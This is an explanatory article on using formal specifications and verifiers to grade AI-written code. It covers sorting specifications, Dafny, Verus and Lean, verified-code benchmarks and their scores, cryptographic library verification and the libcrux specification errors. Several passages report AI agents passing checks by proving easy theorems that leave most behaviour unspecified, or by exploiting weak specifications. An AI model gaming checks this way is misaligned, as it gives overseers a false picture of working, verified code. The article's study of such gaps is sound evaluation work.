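# Which software can be given formal specifications for grading AI-written code

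## How does a formal specification grade a program?

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program does what a precise written statement requires, with a proof that a computer can check. Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, traces the idea to the 1960s, when Tony Hoare, Edsger Dijkstra and others developed logical methods for reasoning about programs. Engineers have mostly kept these methods for a few high-stakes components such as operating system kernels, compilers and cryptographic code, because a proof is often three to ten times as long as the program and large projects take experts years. Large language models, the AI systems that now write a good deal of new code, have revived interest because they can attempt the proofs and because the code they write needs checking.

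A specification is a formal statement of what a program must do, and a verifier is software that checks a proof that the code meets it. The verifiers that matter most here are Dafny, Verus, Lean and Rocq (until recently Coq). If the verifier accepts the proof, the code meets the specification on every input that the specification allows. Tests, the usual check, only compare the program's output with the right answer on some inputs. A program that passes them may still fail on another input, and no finite set of tests covers every input to a function that takes a list of any length. Researchers call producing code and proof together verified code generation, or vericoding. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) contrasts vericoding with "vibe coding" from a plain-language description.

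A specification for a single function gives the function's name, the types of its inputs and output, its preconditions, and its postconditions. Preconditions are what the code may assume about its inputs, and postconditions are what must be true of the result when the preconditions hold.

### Sorting, and how to get it wrong

Sorting is the standard first example. Everyone knows what a sorting program should do, and the obvious first specification of it is badly wrong.

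For a function that sorts a list of whole numbers, the obvious postcondition is that the output is in order, meaning no number is larger than any number after it. A program that ignores its input and always returns an empty list satisfies this postcondition, because an empty list has no numbers to be out of order. The verifier correctly accepts this program, which meets the specification as written.

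A function that must sort an array in place can also meet the "in order" postcondition without sorting. It cannot return an empty array, but it can overwrite the numbers. Appel (2013), a computer scientist at Princeton, has students replace the body of a sorting function with code that fills the array with zeros, then prove that this version meets the postcondition. *Another classic mis-specification*, from University of Washington course notes, has a loop that writes 1 into the first place, 2 into the second and so on, which also meets the postcondition.

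The specification must also require the output to be a rearrangement of the input, with each number occurring as many times as before. The whole specification takes three lines in Dafny.

```
method Sort(s: seq<int>) returns (r: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |r| ==> r[i] <= r[j]
  ensures multiset(r) == multiset(s)
```

Each line that begins with `ensures` is a postcondition. A multiset is a collection in which order doesn't matter but the number of copies does. For the input [3, 1, 2], some candidate outputs fare like this:

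| Output | In order? | Rearrangement of the input? | Accepted by both clauses? |
|---|---|---|---|
| [] | yes | no | no |
| [0, 0, 0] | yes | no | no |
| [1, 2] | yes | no | no |
| [3, 1, 2] | no | yes | no |
| [1, 2, 3] | yes | yes | yes |

A specification for sorting can require that the output be in order and that it be a rearrangement of the input. Three different numbers have six rearrangements, only one of which is in order, so the two clauses together allow only one answer. Neither clause is enough alone. With only the rearrangement clause, a program that returns its input unchanged would pass. The rearrangement clause must also count how many times each number appears. If it only required the same numbers to appear, the specification would accept [1, 2] for the input [2, 1, 2].

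A specification that fixes every result the user cares about, as this one does for whole numbers, is a full functional specification. The sorting contract in the survey *Loop invariants* (2012) applies only to elements with a total order, meaning that any two different elements have a definite order. *Djinnlang* (2026), which describes a new specification language, requires the same condition for a proof that sorting has just one possible result. Records sorted by surname don't meet this condition. Two people called Smith can appear in either order, and both outputs satisfy both clauses. If the user wants them to stay in their original order (a stable sort), the specification needs a further clause.

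A specification is too weak if it accepts a wrong program, such as a sorting specification that only requires the output to be in order. It is too strong if it rejects a right one. For example, if a sorting specification requires each number to be "smaller than" the next instead of "no larger than" it, the input [2, 1, 2] has no acceptable output, because the two equal numbers can't satisfy the condition. Every program then fails, including the correct ones. Small mistakes like this are easy to make. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (Feng, Kurin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function that must decide whether an array was in order before somebody rotated it. The draft postcondition states that if the function returns "true", the array has the property, so a function that always returns "false" meets the condition on every input. Changing "if" to "if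 and only if" fixes this.

One way to look for weakness in a specification is to find, for each clause, a wrong output that only that clause excludes. *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025), a set of programming tasks in Lean, does this for a function that deletes the element at a given index. The precondition is that the index lies inside the array. The postcondition has three parts: the result is one element shorter, everything before the index is unchanged, and everything after it has moved one place left. For the array [1, 2, 3, 4, 5] and index 2, the right answer is [1, 2, 4, 5]. The length clause excludes [1, 2, 4], the clause about earlier elements excludes [2, 2, 4, 5], and the clause about later ones excludes [1, 2, 4, 4]. Finding such outputs shows that each clause is needed, but it can't show that no clause is missing, and published specifications do contain such gaps.

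### What happens in a graded task

The task starts as a file containing the specification, any definitions it depends on (such as what "in order" means), and gaps for the code and proof. The AI model may read the specification but not edit it. In the procedure of Bursuc and colleagues, the model returns the program, the proof and any helper functions, and a script inserts them into the gaps in the original file.

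The submission then goes through two checks. A validation step confirms that it has not changed the specification and assumes nothing without proof, and then the verifier runs on the completed file. A submission must pass both checks, with no partial credit. After a failure, the model receives the error messages and may try again, up to a fixed limit. Bursuc and colleagues allow five attempts on most tasks, and *ALGOVERI* by Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), a benchmark of textbook algorithms, typically allows fifteen rounds of repair.

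A correct program fails if its proof is missing or faulty, even though it would pass a test suite. Zhao and colleagues point out that the pass rate on such tasks therefore measures proving as well as programming. In another way, formal grading is more lenient than a human examiner. The sorting specification constrains only the result, so a slow bubble sort and a fast merge sort both satisfy it. Zhao and colleagues wanted particular algorithms, so they had to add a second language model to judge, without proof, whether each accepted program used the one requested.

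Although the verifier can reason about programs, the model still has to write a proof, mostly because of loops. A loop may run any number of times, and the verifier cannot follow each run separately. The model must therefore supply a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the loop starts and after every pass. Tan gives the example of a loop that adds up the numbers from 1 to *n*, with the postcondition that the total *s* equals *n*(*n* + 1)/2. The loop keeps a counter *i* that starts at 0, and each pass increases *i* by one and adds the new *i* to *s*. The invariant is that *s* = *i*(*i* + 1)/2 and that *i* never exceeds *n*.

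The verifier must prove three things. First, the formula holds at the start, when *i* and *s* are both 0. Second, if it holds before a pass, it holds after it, because the new total is *i*(*i* + 1)/2 + (*i* + 1), which equals (*i* + 1)(*i* + 2)/2, the formula for the next value of *i*. Third, the postcondition holds when the loop stops. At that point *i* is no longer less than *n*, and it never exceeds *n*, so it equals *n* and the invariant becomes the postcondition. The algebra is routine once someone has found the invariant. For a simple insertion sort, the invariant is that the part of the array already processed is in order and that the whole array is still a rearrangement of the input.

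### Two families of verifier

Dafny and Verus are auto-active verifiers. Dafny is a language designed for verification, and Verus checks programs in Rust, a language for fast low-level code. In both, the writer annotates the program with preconditions, postconditions, invariants and occasional intermediate assertions. The verifier turns the annotated program into logical claims, called proof obligations, and passes them to an SMT solver, an automatic logic engine that searches for values that would make a claim false and reports when none can exist. Lean and Rocq are interactive provers, in which the writer builds the proof step by step, usually with commands called tactics that transform the remaining goal until nothing is left to prove.

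Zhao and colleagues print one small search function in Dafny, Verus and Lean, and the three solutions show how the work differs between the languages. The function takes a sorted list and a target number. Sortedness, which is a postcondition of a sorting function, is the main precondition here. The function must return the position where every earlier number is smaller than the target and every number from there on is at least as large. For [1, 3, 3, 7] and the target 3, only position 1 fits, counting from 0. All three solutions have to justify the same step, in which the program finds a number at least as large as the target and concludes that all the later ones are too.

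The Dafny solution states that conclusion on one line, and the solver proves it. The Verus solution first converts Rust's machine integers into mathematical ones, then gives the solver the comparison it needs. The Lean solution writes out the argument in two cases. If the later position is the one just examined, the conclusion is immediate. Otherwise, the precondition guarantees that the number there is at least as large as the one just examined, and the two inequalities together give the conclusion.

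The solver may run forever or return "unknown" on a true claim, with no explanation, and Ye and colleagues describe proofs that rely on solvers as brittle and hard to debug. An interactive proof has visible intermediate steps, but the writer must find each one and know which existing theorems to cite. The models that Zhao and colleagues tested often cited Lean theorems that do not exist.

The wording of a specification also affects how hard it is to prove that a program meets it. *Insertion Sort*, a chapter of the online Rocq textbook Software Foundations, defines "in order" in two equivalent ways, first by comparing neighbouring elements and then by comparing the elements at any two positions. A direct proof that insertion sort works is much harder with the second definition. Two benchmarks can therefore pose the same problem in the same language and differ in difficulty.

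Some tools now combine automatic and interactive proof. Feng and colleagues use Velvet, a verifier that runs inside Lean and calls automatic solvers. For a function that tests whether a number is not prime, Velvet generated fifteen proof obligations and proved fourteen automatically. The fifteenth needed an interactive proof because it relies on a fact from number theory, that a number above 1 is prime exactly when no whole number from 2 up to its square root divides it.

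The families also differ in what a reader must trust. The trusted base is everything that must be correct for the proof to mean anything, including the specification, the verifier and the compiler. With Dafny, it also includes the SMT solver, and Zhao and colleagues note that Z3, a widely used one, is a very large program with a history of bugs. Lean passes every finished proof to a small kernel, a core program whose only job is to check proofs, so a mistake in the surrounding automation cannot get a false proof accepted. This gives Lean an advantage for grading AI-written code, but a smaller one than it looks, because both families must trust the specification, and the kernel cannot detect an omission such as a missing rearrangement clause.

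### Three conditions

Sorting suits this kind of grading for three reasons, and other software may lack any of them.

People agree on what sorting should do. Such agreement has to exist before anyone writes a specification, because no proof can show that a specification is the right one. Software Foundations explains that the real requirement is an informal idea in somebody's mind, and that formal methods start only after someone has written it down. It advises stating the specification in two different ways and proving them equivalent, as it does with the two definitions of "in order". This guards against mistakes in writing the specification, but it doesn't help when a program's users want different things.

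The specification of sorting is also shorter and simpler than any sorting program, and it doesn't include a method for sorting. The primality specification is likewise simpler than its program. It counts all the divisors of a number, which would be too slow on large inputs, while the program stops at the square root, and the proof shows that the two agree. For a function that applies a company's table of discounts, however, the plainest specification may be the table itself. The specification then repeats the program, and the proof won't catch a wrong entry copied into both. Bursuc and colleagues found that existing benchmark specifications sometimes repeat an implementation outright, and Ye and colleagues wrote theirs so that a model could not paste them in as code.

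Finally, a sorting function uses only a list in memory, and the verifier has an adequate mathematical description of lists. A proof covers every execution that the verifier's model of the world allows, and no others. Even whole numbers need such a model. Dafny's ordinary integers have no upper limit, so Tan's summing loop is correct for every *n*. In Rust with signed 32-bit integers, the same loop's total overflows once *n* reaches 65,536, and Verus would reject the loop until the writer added a precondition that keeps *n* small or chose a larger type. Verifying a program that saves its sorted list to a disk, or sends it to another machine, also requires a formal description of the disk or the network, called an environment model. The proof assumes this model is correct, so the model also becomes part of the trusted base.

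## What kinds of programs do verified-code benchmarks contain?

A typical task in a verified-code benchmark is a single short function that takes some numbers, a string or a list and returns a value. The benchmarks mostly avoid disks, networks and anything else that would need an environment model. The problems usually come from existing collections for teaching, interview practice or programming contests. The benchmark builders then wrote the specifications or had a language model write them.

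### The Vericoding collection

In September 2025, Bursuc and colleagues released the largest set, which later papers call Vericoding. It contains 12,504 specifications: 3,029 in Dafny, 2,334 in Verus and 7,141 in Lean. After compiling the specifications and checking their quality, they kept 10,868 for their experiments.

These numbers make the set look more varied than it is. One Lean collection, FVAPPS, supplies 4,006 of the remaining tasks. Most of the others are the same problems in three versions, because a language model translated the specifications between languages. Without FVAPPS, the Lean part has 2,361 tasks, which is roughly the number of separate problems. The table shows where they come from and what percentage of them at least one of nine models solved in 2025.

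| Source | Contents | Lean tasks | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APPS | Python coding problems with English statements and tests | 675 | 83.0 | 38.8 | 38.5 |
| NumPy, long set | Functions from the documentation of a Python array library | 603 | 77.9 | 55.8 | 7.6 |
| NumPy, short set | The same library, in a simpler format | 59 | 75.9 | 37.9 | 52.5 |
| DafnyBench | Dafny programs from GitHub and older benchmarks | 440 | 71.9 | 34.8 | 34.1 |
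| VERINA | Small Lean exercises | 189 | 87.3 | 46.8 | 25.4 |
| VerifiedCogen | Rust programs from JetBrains Research | 172 | 95.9 | 77.9 | 44.2 |
| HumanEval | Short Python functions | 161 | 93.2 | 26.1 | 8.1 |
| BigNum | Arithmetic on very large numbers | 62 | 48.4 | 4.8 | 12.9 |

APPS and NumPy together make up more than half of the 2,361 tasks. One APPS task is to count the multiples of *k* between *a* and *b*. Its specification defines the answer as ⌊*b*/*k*⌋ − ⌊(*a* − 1)/*k*⌋, so a program that evaluates this formula passes, with little left to prove. The NumPy tasks cover array operations, many of them on floating-point numbers, which raise additional problems.

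One HumanEval task is to compute a sequence that starts 0, 0, 2, 0 and in which each later term is the sum of the four before it. The Lean specification defines the sequence as a relation between positions and values, which Lean cannot run as a program. GPT-5 solved the task by writing a function that keeps track of the last four terms and proving by induction that all four are always correct.

Bursuc and colleagues wrote the BigNum tasks themselves. They simplified 13 functions of the kind that cryptographic software uses, then made 62 tasks from them by varying which helper functions each task provides. The addition task represents a number as a list of binary digits with the lowest digit first, so [1, 1] stands for 3. The postcondition requires that the result contain only 0s and 1s and that its value equal the sum of the two input values. For [1, 1] and [1], the answer is [0, 0, 1], which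 stands for 4, or the same list with extra zeros at the end. The specification doesn't describe how to carry a digit, so the model has to work that out and prove it correct. BigNum was the hardest source in both Dafny and Verus.

Bursuc and colleagues give no breakdown by data type. The closest count is in *VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026), which draws its problems from the programming sites LeetCode and Codeforces. Of the LeetCode problems that passed its first screening, 73% are tagged "array", 28% "math", 26% "dynamic programming" (building an answer up from the answers to smaller cases), 17% "sorting" and 17% "greedy". A problem can have several tags. Vericoding has a similar mix of sources, so arrays and whole numbers probably dominate there too.

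The results people usually quote from Vericoding, 82% in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean, count a task as solved if any of the nine models solved it. The best single models did less well. Claude Opus 4.1 solved 67.5% in Dafny, and GPT-5 solved 30.9% in Verus and 17.9% in Lean. Bursuc and colleagues suggest that Verus is harder than Dafny because models must handle the limits of machine integers, and that models had learned Lean mainly from mathematics.

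Part of the gap between languages comes from the specifications, though. On HumanEval, the nine models together solved 93% of the Dafny tasks and 8% of the Lean ones, but the Lean specifications, unlike the Dafny ones, come from *CLEVER*, a separate benchmark by Thakur, Lee and colleagues (2025). Zhao and colleagues object that success in one language may only require passing a trivial safety check, while the "same" problem in another requires a full correctness proof.

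### The same algorithm in three languages

AlgoVeri, by Zhao and colleagues, covers 77 textbook algorithms, including heaps, sorting, shortest paths, maximum flow and Gaussian elimination. Experts wrote the specifications by hand in Dafny, Verus and Lean, with the same meaning in all three. The problems are harder than those in a typical coding interview.

The hard part is proving properties of a whole data structure. A red-black tree, for example, is a search tree that uses node colours to stay balanced. Verifying a rotation, which rearranges a few neighbouring nodes, is fairly easy. Verifying a complete insertion is much harder, because the proof must show that every path from the root to a leaf still contains the same number of black nodes. Graph algorithms often need ghost state, which consists of variables used only in the proof, such as a record of the nodes already visited.

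In one run with up to fifteen rounds of repair, Gemini 3 Flash solved 40% of the tasks in Dafny, 25% in Verus and 8% in Lean. GPT-5.3 Codex, with eight rounds, solved 43% in Dafny and 12% in each of the other two. These figures exclude accepted programs that used the wrong algorithm. Dafny therefore still leads when the languages share specifications. However, Zhao and colleagues concede that some of the shared specifications are unnatural in Lean, which may lower its scores. Both models are also older than the ones that did best on other sets in autumn 2026, so the scores probably understate what current models can do.

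### What the model receives and what it writes

In Vericoding and AlgoVeri, the model receives a specification and writes the code and proof. Other benchmarks divide the work differently, and *VeriBench*, by Miranda, Daruru and colleagues, leaves the most to the model, which receives an ordinary Python program and must write everything else in Lean.

| Set | Size | Language | Origin of the problems | Model receives | Model writes |
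|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vericoding | 12,504 | Dafny, Verus, Lean | Mixed | Specification | Code and proof |
| AlgoVeri | 77 | Dafny, Verus, Lean | Textbook algorithms | Specification and description | Code and proof |
| FVAPPS | 4,715 | Lean | APPS | Specification and description | Code and proof |
| DafnyBench | 782 | Dafny | Older benchmarks, GitHub | Specification and code | Proof hints |
| VERINA | 189 | Lean | Older benchmarks, student work | Description, or any part of the solution | Any part, or all three |
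| CLEVER | 161 | Lean | HumanEval | Description | Specification, then code and proof |
| VeriContest | 1,006 | Verus | LeetCode, Codeforces | Description, or any part of the solution | Any part, or all three |
| VerifyThisBench | 154 or 481 | Dafny, Why3 and others | Verification competitions | Description | All three |
| VeriBench | 884 | Lean | Python programs | Python code | All three, plus tests |

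The two sizes for VerifyThisBench are the counts that Xie and colleagues and Bursuc and colleagues give.

DafnyBench requires the least writing from the model. It removes the invariants and assertions from working Dafny programs, and the model must restore enough of them for the verifier to accept each program. In June 2024 the best model, Claude 3 Opus, succeeded on 68% of the programs. Bursuc and colleagues repeated the test in 2025, when Claude Opus 4.1 reached 89% and at least one model solved 96%. For their own collection they also removed the code itself, which is why the DafnyBench row in the first table shows a lower score.

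FVAPPS is large because Quinn Dougherty and Ronak Mehta used language models to turn the training half of APPS into Lean specifications. Ye and colleagues point out that no human checked the result. Some tasks involve more than one function, such as one that requires heap insertion and removal, with a proof that removing every element yields a sorted list. GPT-5 solved 38% of the 4,006 usable tasks in 2025, but Bursuc and colleagues reported this separately from their main results because the specifications are weaker and allow more trivial solutions.

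VERINA is a small benchmark that Ye and colleagues built and checked carefully. They translated 49 of its tasks from a Dafny version of MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises, and took 59 from Clover, a set of textbook-style Dafny programs. Students on a verification course adapted the other 81, mostly from LeetCode and similar sites, and these were harder for models. The median program has nine lines and the median specification four. In 2025 the best general model, OpenAI's o3, wrote correct code for 72.6% of the tasks and a correct specification for 52.3%, but a correct proof for only 4.9%, with one attempt at each.

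VERINA scores have since risen. In 2025, the best model that Bursuc and colleagues tested in Lean solved 15% of VERINA when given the specification and five attempts. *P³* (August 2026) reports 59% for Gemini 3 Pro working as an agent with Lean tools, and 72% when the agent planned the program and the proof together. Some of the rise comes from the tools, since the 2025 models received error messages only after each full attempt.

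In CLEVER, the model also writes the specification, working from an English description, and must match it to a hidden one. It then writes a program and proves it correct. Miranda and colleagues report that models fully solved one of the 161 problems in the original study. Later work has mostly attempted part of the task. According to *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026), an audit of CLEVER, the system Goedel-Code-Prover proved 54% of the programs correct when given working implementations, and frontier reasoning models proved at most 23.6%.

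VeriBench's task labels span a much wider range of software than those of the other sets, but its programs are small. More than half of its tasks, 460, concern security, and most of these are pairs of safe and vulnerable programs based on an MIT course. Another 282 have industrial labels such as aerospace, medical devices, cryptography and compilers. Where licences kept Miranda and colleagues from using the industrial code, they wrote short stand-ins. The 32 tasks from Python's standard library are simplified single functions that omit the original's dependencies and some of its corner cases. The main scores exclude the 282 industrial tasks, which were tested separately and only for whether the Lean code compiled.

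Codex with GPT-5.4 and Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 produced Lean files that passed the type checker for every task that Miranda and colleagues scored, but their theorems covered only about a tenth of what the human-written reference theorems required. That estimate comes from a language-model judge whose scores agreed only moderately with human raters' scores until Miranda and colleagues calibrated it, but the gap is still large. An agent can pass the type checker by proving an easy theorem that leaves most of the program's behaviour unspecified.

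Rocq has no well-known counterpart to these sets. In surveying earlier work, Ye and colleagues list two Rocq systems, Rango and PALM, which write only proofs. Rango's accompanying corpus, CoqStoq, contains theorems from open-source Rocq projects. Some of these theorems are about programs, but the statement and any code already exist, so a score on them measures only proof writing.

### Contest problems, and a solved proof task

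VeriContest takes its 1,006 problems from LeetCode and Codeforces, which judge submitted programs automatically, so its solutions have been checked more strictly than those in most benchmarks. Each problem comes with an English description, a Verus specification, a Rust solution that the site accepted, a proof and tests. The median solution is 33 lines long and the median proof is 94, while the longest proof is 1,769.

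In spring 2026, GPT-5.5 wrote correct code from the English description for 97.5% of the problems, a correct specification for 57.2%, and a correct proof for 13.8%, each on the first attempt. It got all three right for 6.8%. On a sample of 200 problems, ten rounds of repair using error messages raised its proof score to 48.5%. Every model wrote better code from English than from the formal specification. When given the specification, the models often copied types that exist only in Verus specifications into the program, which caused syntax errors.

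By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had completed the proof task for all 1,007 problems in one version of VeriContest. Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, translated the Rust programs and their specifications into Lean, and the model proved all 1,325 resulting theorems. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20. The cheaper Claude Sonnet 5.5, at its lowest effort setting, later proved the fifty theorems that had taken longest. Claude Haiku 4.5, an older small model, proved none of a sample of ten.

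LeetCode's "Reverse Integer" illustrates the work involved. The function must reverse the digits of a 32-bit number and return 0 if the result doesn't fit in 32 bits. On each pass, the program moves the last digit of the input to the end of the result, so 123 and 0 become 12 and 3, then 1 and 32, then 0 and 321. The loop invariant is that continuing from the current pair always leads to the right answer. Opus 5.5 found it and finished the proof in about two minutes. The specification reverses the digits in almost the same way, but with integers of unlimited size, so a large part of the proof shows that the machine arithmetic doesn't cause errors.

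Serbanuta and colleagues work for Asymptotic, the company that built the verifier. Their agents had Lean feedback, up to forty official checks, and worked examples. The team also ran VeriContest's own Verus task on the 50 problems with the longest proofs, allowing ten attempts. Opus 5.5 solved 49 of them, 18 on the first attempt. The Verus proofs had been public since May, so the model may have seen them in training. This is less of a concern for the Lean proofs, because no Lean proofs of these theorems existed before.

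Two kinds of task are therefore close to solved for programs of this size: restoring the hints in DafnyBench, and proving VeriContest solutions that someone else has written and specified. The October result doesn't cover the other half of VeriContest, in which the model writes the specification itself. VERINA and AlgoVeri also require the model to write a program that it can prove correct, and the published scores on those benchmarks are lower.

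### Why these programs

A contest problem already has a careful English statement, example inputs and accepted solutions, so a benchmark builder only has to add the specification and perhaps a proof. A solution's output depends only on its inputs, which makes it easy to check. Xie and colleagues could therefore generate a median of 2,610 wrong outputs per problem and test whether the specification rejected them. A program that updates a database would first need a model of its environment.

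Reusing old collections also makes the benchmarks overlap. HumanEval problems appear in CLEVER, VeriBench and Vericoding. Clover's problems went into DafnyBench and VERINA, and Vericoding contains both of those benchmarks. High scores on several of these sets are therefore not independent evidence. Ye and colleagues also warn that models may have been trained on the underlying exercises.

Xie and colleagues are unusually open about what they left out. They screened 3,654 problems and rejected 2,294 before trying to verify anything:

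| Reason for rejection | Problems |
|---|---|
| Features that Verus doesn't support, such as floating-point arithmetic | 1,019 |
| Complex data structures, such as priority queues and search trees | 897 |
| Database queries, shell scripts or concurrency | 200 |
| Data structures that LeetCode keeps hidden | 178 |

Another 354 problems passed the screening, but neither the AI agent nor the human experts could verify a solution within about forty minutes. Nearly half of these required a proof that a greedy or dynamic-programming method always finds the best answer. The filtering made the set easier as well as narrower, with the share of LeetCode problems labeled "easy" rising from 26% before screening to 40% after it.

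Serbanuta and colleagues had to adapt some of the remaining problems for Lean. They rewrote the code or a specification helper for 27 of them, for instance by replacing a floating-point square root with an integer one and hash tables with plain lists. They checked that the meaning stayed the same, but the features they replaced are common in everyday Rust.

These benchmarks also usually don't check running time. *P³* notes that an agent can pass VERINA and AlgoVeri tasks with an exponential-time program, which would be useless on a large input. The tasks are also small. Bursuc and colleagues say a solution to one of their tasks typically needs fewer than 100 lines, and Ye and colleagues describe their tasks as simple and standalone, unlike real verification projects. Repository-level sets, such as VeruSAGE-Bench, draw on real Rust projects instead. The function-level sets contain almost no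 programs that store files, communicate with other machines, control hardware or interact with a user.

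## Which software comes with a specification that can be reused?

Some software has to behave the same way whoever writes it. A message encrypted on one company's phone must decrypt on another's, and a program compiled for Arm processors must run on Arm chips from any maker. Standards bodies and manufacturers therefore publish exact descriptions of such software, and a verification team can translate one into a formal language instead of deciding for itself what the program should do. Sometimes the team can use a mathematical definition instead, such as the definition of a remainder in division. A team that has neither a published description nor a mathematical definition can use an older, trusted program as the specification.

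### Cryptographic algorithms

ML-KEM is a method for two parties to agree on a secret key, designed to resist quantum computers. The US standards agency NIST defines it in numbered steps of pseudocode. Ho, Fournet and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean*, copied those steps into Lean to verify parts of SymCrypt, the cryptographic library that Windows uses. Their specification uses strings of bits where the standard does, although a program would use bytes. It also keeps the standard's loops where a single expression could replace them, and a separate proof shows that the expression agrees with the loop. A reviewer can therefore compare the specification with the standard almost line by line.

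Their Lean specifications run as programs, though slowly, so they also check the copy against official test vectors, which are inputs with published answers. They prove claims made in the standard too, such as the limit on how often ML-KEM's decryption fails.

A specification of this kind can leave out nearly everything about how the code works. ML-KEM does its arithmetic with remainders modulo 3329, so the program must repeatedly reduce numbers to below 3329. The reducing function has one precondition, that the input *x* is less than 2 × 3329, and one postcondition, that the result is the remainder of *x* divided by 3329. The example Rust function from Ho and colleagues computes this remainder without dividing. It multiplies *x* by 1,290,168, which is 2³² / 3329 rounded up, and drops the last 32 binary digits to get a quotient. Then it subtracts 3329 times the quotient from *x*. For *x*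 = 5000, the quotient is 1 and the result is 1671.

A tool called Aeneas translates the Rust function into Lean. Lean's automation then proves that no step overflows or goes below zero, and that the result is the correct remainder. A programmer who finds a faster method can keep the specification and redo only the proof.

Ho and colleagues verified 16,700 lines of Rust with 237,000 lines of Lean. AI agents wrote most of the proofs and helped draft the specifications, which experts designed and reviewed. Reviewers can concentrate on the much smaller part that Lean can't check, including the copied standards and the main theorem statements.

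HACL\*, an older library, has 245,000 lines of F\*, a language for writing programs together with proofs. Its tools generate 135,000 lines of C and assembly from them. Firefox and Linux use some of this code. Bhargavan (2026), who worked on the library, reports in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* that in nine years the developers twice found errors in their specifications and had to change the code and the proofs. Bhargavan adds that users more often found bugs in the 1,800 lines of unverified C around the generated code.

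Fiat Crypto, a Rocq project from MIT, gets its specification from mathematics. The user supplies a prime number and some choices about how to store large numbers, and the tool generates arithmetic code with a proof that every result equals the mathematical one modulo that prime. Google's Chrome browser uses code from Fiat Crypto.

Amazon's s2n-bignum applies the same idea to assembly code, the human-readable form of machine instructions. Experts wrote its arithmetic routines by hand for Arm and x86 processors, and *The s2n-bignum library of formally verified ECC software* (Harrison, 2024) states that every function has a mathematical proof. A typical theorem assumes that certain registers and memory locations hold the inputs, and concludes that memory holds the correct number after the instructions run. The mathematical part is short, and the rest specifies where things are stored. Amazon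 later added the disk-encryption method AES-XTS. Its assembly code processes five blocks of data at once, and *Formally verified AES-XTS* (Amazon Web Services) describes it as too complex for manual review to guarantee its correctness.

*s2n-bignum-bench* (Rao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) turned this library into a test for language models. Each of the 2,284 tasks contains a theorem that experts had stated and proved in HOL Light, an interactive prover, with the proof removed. The model writes only the proof, since the code and specification already exist. Of the tasks, 859 are main theorems, each about a whole routine, and the rest are supporting facts. At its high-effort setting, GPT-5.3-Codex proved 121 of the 2,284 theorems (5.3%), but none of the main ones.

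That score is weak evidence of what current models can do. GPT-5.3-Codex had one attempt per task and no error messages, and the prompt contained little beyond the theorem. Only 766 of its answers were valid HOL Light, including 48 of its answers to the 859 main theorems. Claude Opus 5.5 had far more help when it completed the VeriContest proofs. Nobody has reported a run with comparable help on s2n-bignum-bench, which Rao and colleagues present as an initial baseline.

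Even a full functional specification of cryptographic code does not rule out timing leaks, which can sometimes let an attacker work out the secret key by measuring how long a program takes. Ho and colleagues prove only that the results are correct, and SymCrypt's developers test the compiled code for timing leaks. Rao and colleagues note that recent work on s2n-bignum also formalises rules against such leaks, but their benchmark does not include that work.

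### The libcrux dispute

The copied standard can itself be wrong, and such errors became part of a public dispute in February 2026. Cryspen, the company where Bhargavan is chief research scientist, develops libcrux, a cryptographic library in Rust, and verifies parts of it with Hax, a tool that translates Rust into F\*. On 5 February, Symbolic Software, a firm that audits cryptographic software, published vulnerabilities in libcrux and related libraries. Its *On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography* (2026) contrasts these vulnerabilities with Cryspen's advertising of libcrux as "formally verified".

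One of the worst bugs was in hpke-rs, a library for encrypting messages to a public key. A 32-bit message counter returned to zero after about four billion messages, so the library would reuse a number that must never repeat under the same key. With some ciphers, an attacker could then read or forge messages.

Bhargavan replied on 12 February that bugs in verified projects keep appearing in the unverified parts, such as wrappers and platform-specific code, while large verified components have had none. He acknowledged two recent bugs in libcrux, one of them his own, and said both were in unverified code. He wrote that not all of libcrux was verified, that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code, and that Cryspen was making its documentation more precise.

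Symbolic Software responded by reporting three errors in the files that specify ML-KEM and prove the code correct. Its paper *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code*, which calls Cryspen "CE Labs", traces the first error to a copied constant. Rounding a division to the nearest whole number requires adding half the divisor first. ML-KEM's compression step divides by 3329, so the specification correctly adds 1664. Decompression divides by 2 to the power *d*, where *d* is the number of bits per value, but the specification still adds 1664.

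| *d* | Compressed value | Result in libcrux's specification | Result in the standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 832 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2496 | 1665 |
| 4 | 1 | 312 | 208 |
| 10 | 1 | 4 | 3 |

The second error was a missing conversion step in the specification of encryption. The third was a false lemma that numbers between 0 and 4095 fit into a single bit. The first two errors were in the specification, and the Rust code was correct.

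F\* would have rejected these claims if it had checked them, but Cryspen's default build settings made it accept the relevant modules without proof. The project's status page still listed those modules as fully verified. Symbolic Software also accused Cryspen of blocking its account, closing its proposed fixes and later adopting them. Bhargavan doesn't discuss these accusations in his post, but he asks reviewers to be constructive and patient.

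The vulnerabilities that could harm users were outside the proved part. The three ML-KEM errors were in files that Cryspen's documentation counted as verified, but no verifier had checked the claims that would have exposed them. As far as the published findings go, Bhargavan's statement therefore holds for code whose proofs F\* had checked, but Symbolic Software was right that the documentation claimed more than that. In *Verification Theatre* (2026, last revised in June), Symbolic Software's Nadim Kobeissi counts thirteen vulnerabilities, nine in unverified code and four in specifications and proofs. The fourth error in specifications and proofs is a wrong specification of multiplication in ML-DSA, a digital signature standard, and it undermines the proofs that assume it. Kobeissi found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified library, but reports that the two projects differ in how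 they document their scope and in whether they run the proofs after every change.

The wrong constant in libcrux's decompression formula made the specification reject correct code and accept faulty code, so an AI model graded against it would have had to write a faulty ML-KEM to pass. Running the specification on official test vectors, as Ho and colleagues do with theirs, would very probably have exposed the error, because encryption decompresses every message with *d* = 1, where the formula is wrong for both possible inputs, 0 and 1.

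### From algorithms to the Signal protocol

A messaging application combines many cryptographic functions, and its users care whether outsiders can read their messages. The specification of a protocol therefore includes an attacker in its environment model, and describes what the attacker can do and which secrets must still stay safe.

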